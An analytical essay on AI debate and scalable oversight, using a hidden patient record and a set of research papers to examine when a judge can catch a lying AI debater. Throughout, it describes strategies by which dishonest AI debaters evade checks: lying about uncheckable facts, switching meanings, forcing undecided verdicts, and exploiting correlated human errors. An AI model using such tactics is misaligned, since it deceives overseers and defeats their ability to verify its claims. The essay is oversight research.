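Debate makes this much less work. Alice has to keep the total at eight, so if she lies that patient 9 recovered, which the judge can't check, she must also lie by denying someone else's recovery. If she denies patient 13's, which the judge can check, Bob points to that claim, the judge makes one telephone call, and Alice loses.

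Now suppose that patient 13 has moved abroad and nobody can reach them. Everything the judge can find out is consistent with patient 13 having recovered and patient 9 not, but it is also consistent with the reverse. Alice can claim the reverse without contradicting the published total or any patient who can be reached by telephone, so the loss of one source has again left the judge unable to decide the question.

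A reader commenting on the essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* similarly states that debate relies on the existence of a tree of sub-questions in which a person can verify the answer at every leaf, and can verify each higher answer if the ones below it are correct. In the telephone example, the leaves are the published total and the nineteen other patients. The judge needs access to all of them, even though one telephone call may decide the debate.

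### What the second oracle models

Most debate theory avoids the issue by giving the debaters and the judge the same oracle. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, by Brown-Cohen and Irving, gives the debaters a separate oracle, which at first seems to model hidden facts.

*H* is the human oracle, *D* is the debaters' oracle, and ⊥ means "I don't know". When asked about patient 9, *D* returns an answer and *H* returns ⊥.

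But the model also assumes that people could reach the debaters' answers by a longer route, and this rules the patient out. In symbols, a program *M* that can query only *H* reproduces every answer *D* gives:

*M*ᴴ(*z*) = *D*(*z*) for every query *z*.

If a program can work out *D*'s answers from *H* alone, then two worlds with the same *H* must also have the same *D*, so a liar's false answers about *D* would be inconsistent with *H*. Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge that for some pairs of oracles there is "no hope of doing anything interesting" with *H* alone. The coin and the patient's record are such cases.

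The second oracle models expertise that takes a long time to spell out. Suppose a debater's argument has 1,000 steps, and explaining any one of them to a person takes another 1,000. The full argument then has a million steps, but with the recursive protocol Alice writes only about 2,000. Obfuscated arguments threaten this reduction, and the model represents them too, through the queries to which *D* itself returns ⊥.

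Brown-Cohen and Irving consider a version for human judges that is as long as the AI's entire training data. The model therefore covers a fact the AI learned from text the judge could also read, however long checking it would take, but not a fact from a file the judge may never open. Modelling the hidden fact would require dropping the assumption about *M*, and the two-world derivation would then apply.

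### Inventing a consistent false world

The derivation assumes that the liar can invent a consistent false world. Some world with the opposite answer must agree with everything the judge can query, and the liar must be able to say what an honest debater in that world would say. This is trivial for a coin toss. It is nearly as easy for patient 9, because Alice can report the true record with one entry reversed.

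The assumption fails when no such world exists, for example because the judge could telephone all the other patients. It can also fail when such a world exists but the liar can't find it. Suppose that before the trial ended, the company published a cryptographic fingerprint of its records, a short code that anyone can compute from the file. Other files with the same fingerprint would exist, but nobody could realistically produce one. The derivation would still rule out a guarantee against liars with unlimited computing power, but not one against liars with realistic computing power.

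A liar may also not know what the judge can check. If Alice says that patient 9 went back to work on 3 June, the judge may turn out to have the employer's attendance sheet. The derivation allows for a liar who happens to avoid every claim the judge could disprove, because a guarantee has to hold whatever the liar says. A real liar has to guess which claims are safe, and if each invented detail had an independent 5% chance of contradicting something the judge could check, twenty details would expose the liar about 64% of the time.

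Honest debaters therefore have good reason to ask for details, and liars have good reason to invent as few as possible. Asking for details helps the judge more when the hidden fact is closely connected to others. In the table of Chiesa and colleagues, the results for different molecules are independent random bits, so changing one row does not affect the others. Most facts about the world are connected to other facts. A patient who recovers may stop buying medicine and start going to work, for example, and some of this will be on record. Other facts, such as the result of a coin toss, leave almost no evidence.

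A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes a similar point about knowledge an AI has learned from huge numbers of examples, such as how to translate a language. The commenter suspects that a debater who lied about such knowledge would soon contradict themselves. This seems plausible for a language, where each word appears in thousands of sentences, but it is a conjecture. It also doesn't help with patient 9, where Alice has to change only one entry.

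### Questioning separate copies

Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination to stop dishonest debaters from changing their story. An AI system can be saved and copied, so a debater may question a copy of its opponent from the time of an earlier statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate went afterwards, and copies can't communicate with each other. The questioner can ask several times and show the judge one of the answers.

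The researchers needed this because dishonest debaters were exploiting ambiguity. In one physics debate, about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's "displacement" increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill over, but the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater switched between the two meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked. A copy from the start of the debate has to choose a meaning without knowing which step the opponent will attack. If the copies all choose the same meaning, the honest debater attacks the step that is false under that meaning. If they choose different ones, the honest debater shows the judge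 the contradiction.

In theory, cross-examination makes debate much more powerful. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, debate with cross-examination can solve every problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. Cross-examination in effect commits a liar to every part of an enormous answer, while the judge inspects only a few pieces.

But cross-examination does not help with patient 9. Bob can question a hundred copies of Alice, and all of them will say that the patient recovered. The two-world derivation covers this case because a strategy specifies an answer to every question, including questions put to copies. Copies of a liar playing *A*₁ give the same answers as copies of an honest Alice in world 1.

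Cross-examination works better against liars who improvise. Suppose Bob asks for the patient's temperature on day 4, and each lying copy independently picks one of ten plausible values. Two copies will agree on one such question 10% of the time, and on three questions only once in a thousand. Honest copies who have read the file always agree. But lying copies have read it too, so they can answer truthfully about the temperature and anything else that doesn't reveal the outcome. For the few questions that do reveal it, they can follow a fixed rule for altering the record. Barnes and colleagues worry that cross-examination rewards debaters for coordinating with their own copies while remaining unpredictable to the opponent's, but a liar who has changed only one entry needs very little coordination.

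Doubly-efficient debate with a randomly varying oracle uses copies of the debaters for a different purpose. As Holland and colleagues restate the protocol, each debater gets a random number from a copy of the other, and they combine the two numbers so that neither debater can bias the result. This keeps the random choices fair, but the facts still have to come from the oracle.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes another way to question copies, to expose a debater who pretends to know something. When Alice uses the obfuscated argument about intervals without prime factors, Bob multiplies two secret primes of his own, gives the product to a fresh copy of her, and asks the same kind of question. If the copy denies that an interval contains a factor Bob knows is there, the judge can confirm the lie with one division. One reader objected that the copy could reply "I don't know".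 The response conceded that nobody had yet formalised when such an answer should count against Alice.

This test is of little use in the trial, because Alice actually knows what the record contains. Bob also can't invent a patient and prove what happened to them, as he can invent a number and reveal its factors. He would have to ask about patients whose outcomes the judge can check, and Alice could tell the truth about all of those. The test would work only if Alice didn't know which patients the judge could check.

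### Claims both debaters accept

Barnes and colleagues also tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is completely honest. If both debaters accept a claim, the judge can then treat it as true. This helps with hidden facts that neither debater has a reason to deny. If Alice and Bob agree on the outcomes for nineteen patients, the judge learns them without opening any records.

The liar will deny the one fact that decides the debate, and faces no penalty for doing so when the judge can't check it. In the two-world derivation, the debaters can agree on everything that worlds 0 and 1 have in common. But those claims are true in both worlds, so they don't help the judge tell which world is real.

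In the original theory, when a debater states the result of a huge computation, the judge must accept it until the opponent refutes it. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* criticizes this rule as strange and favors a judge who assesses each claim on its merits. Neither approach works for patient 9. Nobody can refute "recovered" or "did not recover", so a judge who accepts every unrefuted claim accepts both. A judge who assesses the claims on their merits can only compare how likely each seemed before the debate.

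The assumption that one debater is honest also becomes harder to defend. Barnes and colleagues admit that it may be false, but argue that if the judge prefers honesty to any given lie more than half the time, optimal play is honest and the assumption holds. When the fact is hidden, though, the judge can't prefer honesty more than half the time both when the fact is true and when it is false. If Alice wins 60% of the time when she is honest, she can also win 60% of the time when she is lying.

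The problem is worse in the original game, where the debaters choose their own answers. If the judge starts out 70% confident that patient 9 recovered, both debaters have a reason to say that he did. If both do, the judge will see two experts agree and accept a false claim.

### Leaving the question undecided

The judge could refuse to rule when the outcome depends on something they can't check. One practical way is to disregard factual claims that come without evidence. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, published by FAR.AI, describes debates in which debaters should support such claims with evidence, such as links to scientific papers or code that the judge can run. According to the speaker, this stops the debaters from making things up. If neither side can produce any evidence about patient 9, the judge would declare the question undecided.

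This prevents false verdicts, but it prevents correct ones equally often. The judge still rules yes with the same probability in both worlds, and likewise for no. Yes is correct in world 1 and false in world 0, while no is correct in world 0 and false in world 1. So if the rules keep false verdicts below 1% in both worlds, the honest debater will also win less than 1% of the time.

It may be acceptable for debate to leave questions about hidden facts undecided. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) accept a similar limitation for a different problem in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. The protocol they rely on returns no answer when small changes in the probabilities it starts from would change the result. They point out that these failures don't lead to false outputs, but that the protocol isn't very useful if they are common. With hidden facts, too, usefulness depends on how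 often the system returns no answer. A system that leaves one question in a hundred undecided could be very valuable, but one that returns no answer whenever a dispute touches on private data would be of little use to a company that works mostly with such data.

Undecided verdicts also give a liar a reason to force a draw, which Barnes and colleagues list among the dishonest strategies that worry them. A debater who is losing over a checkable fact can bring up a hidden one and insist that the whole debate depends on it. In the vacation debate, for example, Bob might say that the passport office's internal file contains a note promising delivery by Friday. If the judge then declares the debate undecided, Bob avoids losing.

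The obvious remedy, penalising both debaters for an undecided result, also punishes honest objections. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* quotes an example from Vojtech Kovarik in which a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the chance of winning by 5%, but carries a 10% risk of confusing the judge. The debater will mention the flaw if a confused judge means a draw, but will keep quiet if it means that both sides lose.

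The essay proposes a different scoring system, meant to encourage debaters to concede when they are wrong. A debater earns one point for a reply that seems to defeat the previous argument, loses two if the opponent's next reply seems to defeat it, and gets nothing for conceding. This is meant to discourage lies, assuming the judge can usually recognise a good refutation, but it can discourage true replies when the judge cannot check the fact. Suppose Alice lies about a hidden fact, Bob knows the truth, and each denial convinces the judge half the time. If Bob contradicts Alice, he gains half a point on average, but he loses a whole point on average if she then contradicts him. He does better to concede, which leaves her lie unchallenged. The essay acknowledges that when false refutations are always available, it is reasonable to resign as early as possible.

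Letting the debaters state probabilities has a similar problem. Barnes and Christiano score these probabilities with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score to a debater who states its real belief. They introduced it because a judge who picks the better answer can reward exaggeration. If something has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who claims 99.99% will look better than one who claims 98% in 98% of cases. But a scoring rule compares the stated probability with the outcome, and when the outcome stays hidden, the only available substitute is the judge's opinion. If the judge thinks recovery is 70% likely, a debater scores best by answering 70%, so Bob, who knows that the patient did not recover, would lose points for saying so.

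A sound way to reward admitted ignorance is for the judge to ask whether the information they can query settles whether patient 9 recovered, instead of asking whether the patient recovered. A debater who says it doesn't must describe two worlds that fit everything the judge can look up, one where the patient recovered and one where the patient didn't. The opponent wins by naming a query whose answer contradicts one of these worlds, which the judge checks by making the query. This debate has the same correct answer whether or not the patient recovered, so the two-world derivation doesn't apply to it. It can still be difficult in practice, because the two worlds may take a long time to describe and, as with the cryptographic fingerprint, may be impossible to find.

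Even when this version of debate works, it falls short of what Barnes and Christiano wanted, which was to let people learn anything a model knows, as long as the model can find the answer efficiently. Both debaters know what happened to patient 9, but the winning answer is that the judge has no way to find out.

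## When the judge can check only some of the facts

A debate can't settle what happened to patient 9 if the judge can't see the record, but it may still settle whether most of the patients recovered. Eight of the twenty recovered and twelve did not. If the judge can open every record except patient 9's, the judge will find eleven patients who did not recover. Eleven is more than half of twenty, so most patients did not recover, whatever happened to patient 9.

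In doubly-efficient debate, the judge checks only one claim but must be able to check any of them. This requirement is looser when the argument is robust, meaning that its conclusion stays the same if a small share of its supporting claims turn out to be false. The judge can then accept the conclusion even if some of the claims can't be checked. The share of claims that can be false without changing the conclusion also determines how many of the other claims someone has to check.

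### Checking a sample of papers

Li and colleagues give an example from social science. Alice has written a research paper that relies on a statistical assumption. The judge will accept the assumption if most of the 99 existing papers on the subject are correct and support it, so Alice needs 50 such papers.

Suppose she says that 66 of them support the assumption. If it actually lacks a majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob checks one of the 66 papers at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance of finding a false claim, or about 26%. If he checks ten different papers, he will find one about 96% of the time. The total number of papers hardly matters. If she claimed the same two-thirds support among a million papers, one random check would still catch a false conclusion at least a quarter of the time.

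If Alice instead says that exactly 50 papers support the assumption, a single lie is enough to create a false majority. One random check has a 2% chance of finding that lie, and ten checks have a 20% chance. Bob would have to check 48 of the 50 papers to have at least a 95% chance.

Li and colleagues have Alice lose if her argument is this fragile, even if she is telling the truth about the 50 papers. They argue that people should distrust any argument that combines many fuzzy human judgments and fails if one of them is wrong. This is sensible for scientific evidence, but it rules out some true conclusions. A mathematical proof is as fragile as an argument can be, because one wrong step invalidates it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could submit their mathematical claims as proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and use debate for the messier evidence.

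### Fractional block sensitivity

Li and colleagues use a general measure of fragility called fractional block sensitivity, because most arguments are not simple majority votes. They call a set of claims a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Any 17 of her supporting papers form a sensitive block when she lists 66, but each one is a sensitive block by itself when she lists only 50.

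To decide where to look, Bob gives each claim *i* a weight *t*ᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

ρ = min Σᵢ *t*ᵢ, subject to Σᵢ∈B *t*ᵢ ≥ 1 for every sensitive block *B*.

Bob then picks claim *i* with probability *t*ᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the claims she lied about form a sensitive block, because correcting them would reverse the conclusion. The weights *t*ᵢ of these claims add up to at least 1, so Bob picks one of her lies with probability at least 1/ρ.

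Bob gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. In the example with 50 papers, each paper needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. If a conclusion depends on every one of *n* claims, ρ is *n*.

The weights can differ. Suppose the assumption also depends on a definition that all the papers share. Bob gives the definition a weight of 1 and each paper a weight of 1/17, which raises ρ only from 3.9 to 4.9. He checks the definition about one time in five and one of the papers the rest of the time.

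Arguments like this are probably common. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, notes that most computations in practice will include at least one step where a mistake could make the whole result wrong, such as the step that spells out what the question means. One such step does little harm if the judge can check it, but if the judge can't, support from all 99 papers would not make up for the missing check.

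### Arguments with several levels

Establishing whether a paper is correct may itself require an argument, so Li and colleagues apply the same method repeatedly. The debaters agree beforehand on a limit for ρ and a rule for combining sub-claims, such as a majority vote.

1. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Her answers must support the claim under the agreed rule.
2. Bob computes the fractional block sensitivity. If it is above the limit, Alice loses.
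3. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using his weights, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
4. After *d* levels, the judge rules on the claim that is left.

If Alice's original claim is false, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance at each level of picking another false answer, so over d levels he catches her with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64. An honest Alice never loses, provided she can answer every sub-claim and find a robust way to split each one, so the judge can hold many debates and reject her claim if she loses any of them. In this example, 191 debates are enough to catch a false claim 95% of the time. By comparison, the full argument has 970,299 leaf claims if each claim has 99 sub-claims.

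Bob can do all this without knowing which sub-claims are false, as long as he understands how the conclusion depends on them. This avoids the obfuscated arguments problem for robust arguments, because even a flaw that nobody can locate has to affect enough claims for random checks to detect it.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that learns about human judgment only by asking questions can do much better. If every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the leaf claims are different, a checker needs at least (1 − 2*e*)ρᵈ queries to be right with probability at least 1 − *e*. In the example above, 95% accuracy requires at least 58 queries.

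The proof uses the same method as the 1992 odd-or-even proof, but reverses the true answers in a whole sensitive block that the checker rarely asks about. The checker could have asked about those claims but didn't have enough queries to cover them all, unlike a judge who can't see patient 9's record.

The limit applies to the total number of queries Bob and the judge make. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge needs only one query because Bob has already worked through the entire argument and knows where the lie is. When Bob doesn't know, the judge needs many. Both cases require at least one of the lies to be about something the judge can check.

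### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Li and colleagues set out to improve, handles the same class of robust arguments. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate moves to that sub-claim, and Alice gains points if Bob's next estimates, or the judge's final ruling, show that she was right. The points at stake grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so an honest Alice who eventually catches Bob in an error wins back what she lost earlier.

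The obfuscated argument that RSA-2048 is prime divides the numbers up to its square root into 100 intervals and includes a claim for each that it contains no factor. Bob gives each claim a 99% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't point to an estimate that is badly wrong, and she gains almost nothing from the obfuscation.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates that Alice can't tell from the truth on average. They need robustness only so that an honest Alice can win. If she uses a fragile argument, she may lose even when she is right, but the fragility doesn't make a false claim safer for her. In July 2026 they published a correction to the theorem, which had relied on a faulty definition of robustness. The corrected definition is equivalent to a limit on fractional block sensitivity.

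However, the computation Bob has to do grows with 2³ᑫ, where *q* is the number of sub-claims at each level. For 99 papers, 2³ᑫ has 90 digits, so Alice would have to combine the papers a few at a time. The newer protocol replaces the estimates with random picks. For a majority vote, Bob can work out the weights immediately, but a complicated rule for combining 99 claims could have an enormous number of sensitive blocks.

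The newer guarantee is also stronger than that of prover-estimator debate, which rewards Alice for being right on average over many questions. She could score well there while lying on a small fraction of them, perhaps the ones where lies do the most damage. The protocol of Li and colleagues guarantees a minimum chance of catching her on each question she lies about, and Bob can use the same strategy however she lies.

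### When some papers are out of reach

These theorems still assume that the judge can check whichever leaf claim the debate ends on. Suppose instead that some of Alice's 66 papers rely on confidential data, so neither the judge nor anyone the judge trusts can tell whether those papers are correct.

Alice needs at least 17 lies to turn 49 supporting papers into 66. If the judge can't check 16 of the 66, at least one lie has to be about a paper the judge can check. So if all 50 checkable papers do support the assumption, it has a majority even if Alice lied about the other 16. If the judge can't check 17, every lie can be about one of those papers. The 49 checkable papers would then all pass, and the judge would see the same results whether the true total was 66 or 49.

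The table shows what happens in between, assuming that Alice lies about the uncheckable papers first and that Bob checks different papers at random.

| Uncheckable papers | Checkable papers | Fewest lies among them | Chance that one check finds a lie | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 17 | 26% | 10 |
| 8 | 58 | 9 | 16% | 16 |
| 12 | 54 | 5 | 9% | 24 |
| 16 | 50 | 1 | 2% | 48 |
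| 17 | 49 | 0 | 0% | impossible |

As more facts are hidden, checking therefore becomes slower long before it becomes useless. If Bob already knows which claims are false, one check is enough in each of the first four rows, but his knowledge doesn't help in the last row.

The same reasoning applies to any argument. Bob has to give uncheckable claims a weight of zero, because picking such a claim would tell the judge nothing. He can still find suitable weights as long as every sensitive block includes at least one checkable claim. If a sensitive block consists entirely of uncheckable claims, its weights add up to zero and can't reach 1. Two worlds with opposite conclusions then look identical to the judge, so the impossibility proof for patient 9 applies.

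A cautious judge can count every uncheckable paper as one that doesn't support the assumption. Alice then gains nothing by citing confidential data, but she can lose even when she is honest. If all 66 papers support the assumption but 17 are confidential, she can show the judge only 49.

Counting papers also gives the wrong answer if several of them share a hidden source. Suppose 20 papers have separate authors and methods but all use one confidential data set. If the data are fake, the judge could check everything else in all 20 papers and still be wrong about every one. So the judge should count all 20 as uncheckable, even though the only missing fact is whether the data are real. UK AISI lists hidden shared sources as an open problem, because an AI system could offer many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from the same place.

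### Checking a single AI system

If an argument is robust enough for random checks to expose a false conclusion, the judge may not need a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* describes protocols in which a judge questions one AI system that may be lying. These protocols work under either of two conditions.

The first assumption is that the computation is ε-robust, meaning its output stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. In one version, Alice lists every question the computation asks the oracle, with the answers, and sends the judge a cryptographic fingerprint of the list. This commits her to the list without the judge having to read it. She then gives a short cryptographic proof that these answers lead to the output she claims. The judge asks her to reveal some randomly chosen entries and asks the oracle the same questions. If her output is false, more than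 a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong, so a number of checks proportional to 1/ε is enough to find one.

The length of the computation doesn't affect that number. Other versions don't rely on cryptography, so they work even against a liar with unlimited computing power. They need about the same number of queries if all the questions are fixed in advance, and up to *d* times as many if the questions come in *d* stages that depend on earlier answers.

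Li and colleagues show that ε-robustness, which treats all answers equally, is a special case of low sensitivity, with ρ at most a constant multiple of 1/ε. In the example of the 99 papers, a judge who picks one paper at random from all of them finds one of Alice's 17 lies 17% of the time. Bob picks only from the 66 papers that Alice says support her, which raises the chance to 26%.

The second condition is that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The judge can then test Alice's answers with a single query at a random point, as in Shamir's proof, and the computation doesn't have to be robust. *How to Avoid Debate* points out that any database can be turned into such a polynomial. But the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry in the database. A judge who is missing patient 9's record can't calculate that value, so this method needs someone trustworthy who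 has the complete data.

Some condition of this kind is unavoidable. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no single prover can give a short, quickly checkable proof for every computation that queries an oracle with random answers. The odd-or-even problem from 1992 had already ruled out protocols that are secure against liars with unlimited computing power, and the 2024 result also rules out those that are secure only against liars with realistic computing power. The difficulty is again fragility, because if the output depends on every one of a million random answers, the judge has to check them all.

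*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do these checks with much less computing when the computation is robust. A judge who controls the computer can return an AI system to an earlier saved state. Alice works out her list of answers but doesn't send it. The judge asks for one entry, restores her to the moment just after she finished the list, and asks for another. She can't adjust her second answer to fit the first because she has no memory of giving it. This has the same effect as a cryptographic fingerprint but takes less computing. The guarantee fails if Alice can store notes somewhere that the judge doesn't reset.

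In a small test, the oracle was a program that recognises handwritten digits from six visible pixels. The judge made a median of about 76 queries, while running the largest computation directly would have taken 67 million. The chance of accepting a false output was at most one in a trillion. So few queries can give that much certainty only if roughly 30% of the answers must be wrong to produce a false output, so these computations were far more robust than many real arguments would be. For the largest computation, the judge took an eighth as long as direct evaluation, not counting a one-time preparation step.

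### When the checks themselves go wrong

A person who reads a paper may also misjudge it. Debate theory mostly treats the judge's answers as correct by definition. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead models a person who questions a single AI system and sometimes makes mistakes.

Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check when the person carries it out correctly, and let *c* be the lowest probability that they do so. A false claim then passes with probability at most

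1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The person rejects the claim after one failed check, and accepts it once enough checks have passed to bring the chance of accepting a false claim below a chosen level. If the AI system always answers adequately, the person accepts a true claim with a probability of at least *c*ᵏ, where *k* is the number of checks.

For the 66 papers, *q* is 49/66. If the person checks papers correctly 95% of the time and picks one at random each time, 11 checks keep the chance of accepting a false conclusion below 5%. But the guaranteed chance of accepting a true conclusion is only 0.95¹¹, or 57%. If the person were 99% accurate, it would be 90%. With 50 supporting papers and 95% accuracy, the person would need 157 random checks, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a true conclusion would fall below 0.1%. Fragile arguments are therefore even less suitable when the person checking them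 makes mistakes.

Dividing a task into smaller checks can help if each one is much easier. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to check the product of two large tables of numbers. Multiplying the tables again is an exact test, but it is so demanding that in their example a person may get it wrong about 6% of the time. Five quick random tests, each of which misses a wrong product up to half the time, reduce the chance of accepting a wrong product to about 3% and still accept a correct one at least 91% of the time. Zhang and colleagues assumed these difficulty levels rather than measuring them in people.

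A judge can also reduce errors by asking more people, if their errors are independent. When three people are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. This doesn't work if they all make the same mistake. UK AISI says that human biases are highly correlated across time and between judges. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors. Training may then push AI systems towards those errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation pressure will concentrate an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

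A claim that the judge always misjudges in a liar's favour is as useful to the liar as a hidden fact. Suppose everyone who checks the papers overlooks the same statistical error, and 17 of the 66 papers contain it. Alice can put all her lies in those papers, and the lies will pass every check. The bounds of Zhang and colleagues don't help, because *c* has to hold for each check the person might face, and for these papers it is zero.

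UK AISI proposes a way to check whether such errors could change a conclusion, without knowing where they are. The judge assumes that human answers are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. Bob may choose any set of questions up to that size and replace the human answers with his own. If Alice still wins, the errors could not have changed the outcome. Otherwise, the judge should not trust the result. With ε at 10%, for example, Bob can overturn nine of the 99 papers, so Alice keeps 57 of her 66, still a majority of the 99. At 20% he can overturn 19, leaving her with 47, and she loses even if all her claims are true.

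The limit on Bob is essential because, if the judge accepted every objection, Bob could claim that the data behind all 66 papers were fake. To enforce the limit, UK AISI suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it which answers it would replace. The judge can test the copy on random questions to check that it doesn't replace too many. But the copy would need to have planned its choices for the whole debate in advance, which could be very hard.

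Choosing ε is also difficult. A commenter on the proposal asked how anyone could measure it when many of the questions have no known correct answers. The respondent suggested comparing ordinary human answers with those of larger, more expert teams given more time. Failing that, developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly, though the respondent admitted that this method bases ε on competitiveness rather than safety.

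The fraction also depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters can steer towards unusual questions, nearly all of which people get wrong. UK AISI points out that developers can watch the debaters to find out which questions they ask. The developers would still have to assume that people answer most of those questions correctly.

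The judge often knows which facts are hidden, and in that way they are easier to allow for than the judge's own mistakes. But both use up the same margin. With 66 supporting papers, Alice can lose 16 and keep her majority. If ten of the 66 rely on confidential data, she keeps it only if the judge is wrong about at most six of the others.

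## Evidence that can be produced on demand

A judge who can't look up a fact may still recognise proof of it. Suppose the clinic has given Alice and Bob certified copies of patient 9's record, and either of them may hand one to the judge. If Alice falsely says the patient recovered, Bob can hand over the record and win. The two-world proof no longer applies, because a liar can repeat an honest debater's words but has no genuine record to support them. Alice can foresee this, so she may not lie in the first place, in which case the judge may not need to see the record.

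### The one-pixel game

Irving and colleagues built a website where people could play a game of this kind. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge can't see. One argues that the animal is a cat, and the other that it is a dog. They can write whatever they like and draw rectangles on the photograph, and the judge sees the rectangles on a blank background. Each debater may reveal one pixel per game.

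In the 2018 paper's example, Alice truthfully says that the photograph shows a cat, and that the centre of a small rectangle in it is the cat's green eye. Bob has to argue for a dog, so he says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They go on until they disagree about the colour of one pixel and Bob has no plausible explanation left, and Alice wins by revealing that pixel.

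Alice can describe hundreds of pixels of a photograph in words, and if she gets one wrong, Bob can use the single pixel he is allowed to reveal to show the judge the error. If he doesn't, he concedes that she is right. The judge can therefore accept a long description without seeing any of the picture. Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie once the players knew how to play, but they left formal experiments for later.

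The judge can treat Bob's silence as agreement only because nobody can fake a pixel and Bob has seen the same photograph as Alice. If only Alice had seen it, Bob wouldn't know which of her statements to challenge, so the judge would learn nothing from his silence.

Bob must also be able to refute Alice without revealing more pixels than the rules allow. If she says that the left half contains no green, one green pixel refutes her. If she falsely says that it contains some, he would have to reveal the entire half to refute her. The judge can fix this by requiring her to say where the green is. The first lie that a pixel exposes should decide the game. If the debate continued, Bob could tell a small lie, wait for Alice to use her pixel on it, and then lie freely.

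### Advice that nobody can prove

Since the 1980s, economists have studied the similar problem of how much a decision-maker can learn from informed people who want to influence the decision. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models one informed sender who advises a receiver, who then acts. The sender can't prove anything. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and the receiver learns more when the two want similar things.

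For example, a company knows what percentage of patients improved on its drug, and the regulator considers every figure from 0 to 100 equally likely. The regulator wants an accurate estimate, while the company wants one that is ten points too high. The regulator can't trust an exact figure, because the company would inflate it. But the company can credibly say whether the figure is below or above 30. The regulator then estimates 15 or 65, the midpoint of the reported range. A company whose figure is exactly 30 would like an estimate of 40, which is 25 points from both, so it doesn't care which it reports. Companies below 30 prefer the lower estimate and companies above 30 prefer the higher one. If the company wanted the estimate to be 25 points too high, the regulator would learn nothing.

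Even this much communication depends on a partly shared interest, since the company doesn't want an absurdly high estimate. A debater who wins whenever the judge says yes wants a yes in every case, so it has no such interest in common with the judge.

A result about two senders seems more promising. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) proved that when the unknown has several dimensions, two senders can generally reveal it completely without offering proof, however large their conflict of interest. Suppose a regulator has to set a drug's price and dose. The manufacturer wants too high a price but agrees with the regulator about the dose, while a patients' group wants too high a dose but agrees about the price. The regulator can ask the manufacturer about the dose and the patients' group about the price, and neither gains by lying.

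Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) later tested how far this extends by examining more general sets of possible facts. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, considered a receiver who has limited options and is unsure of the senders' biases. They proved that if full revelation is possible, it is possible in a form where small deviations bring only small punishments.

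None of this helps in a debate about patient 9. Even when their interests conflict sharply with the receiver's, senders may still each agree with the receiver on some question. Alice and Bob have no such question, because their interests in a single verdict are exactly opposed and anything that helps one hurts the other.

### Rivals who can show their records

Honesty has much better prospects when the parties can hide evidence but can't falsify it. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition between such parties reveals the truth.

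Suppose a company runs a trial with 20 patients, and the regulator thinks every number of recoveries from 0 to 20 is equally likely. The company can show a certified total or say nothing. If the regulator takes silence to mean the average, ten, every company with more than ten recoveries will show its total. Silence then means ten or fewer, which averages five, so companies with six to ten recoveries will show theirs too. The same reasoning applies repeatedly until only a company with no recoveries has any reason to stay silent. A sceptical regulator can therefore learn the total without a second party.

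A naive regulator, who always takes silence to mean ten recoveries, will overestimate every company with fewer. But a rival who can show the same certified total and wants a low estimate corrects this. If eight patients recovered, the company says nothing and the rival shows the total. If twelve recovered, the company shows it.

Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed, and is not generally sufficient if the decision-maker isn't. But if the parties' interests are opposed enough, competition can make up for the decision-maker's lack of sophistication or information. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the condition for full revelation: whatever the truth is, some sender must want the receiver to know it. In a yes-or-no debate with fixed sides, one debater always wants the judge to know the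 truth, so this result applies there too.

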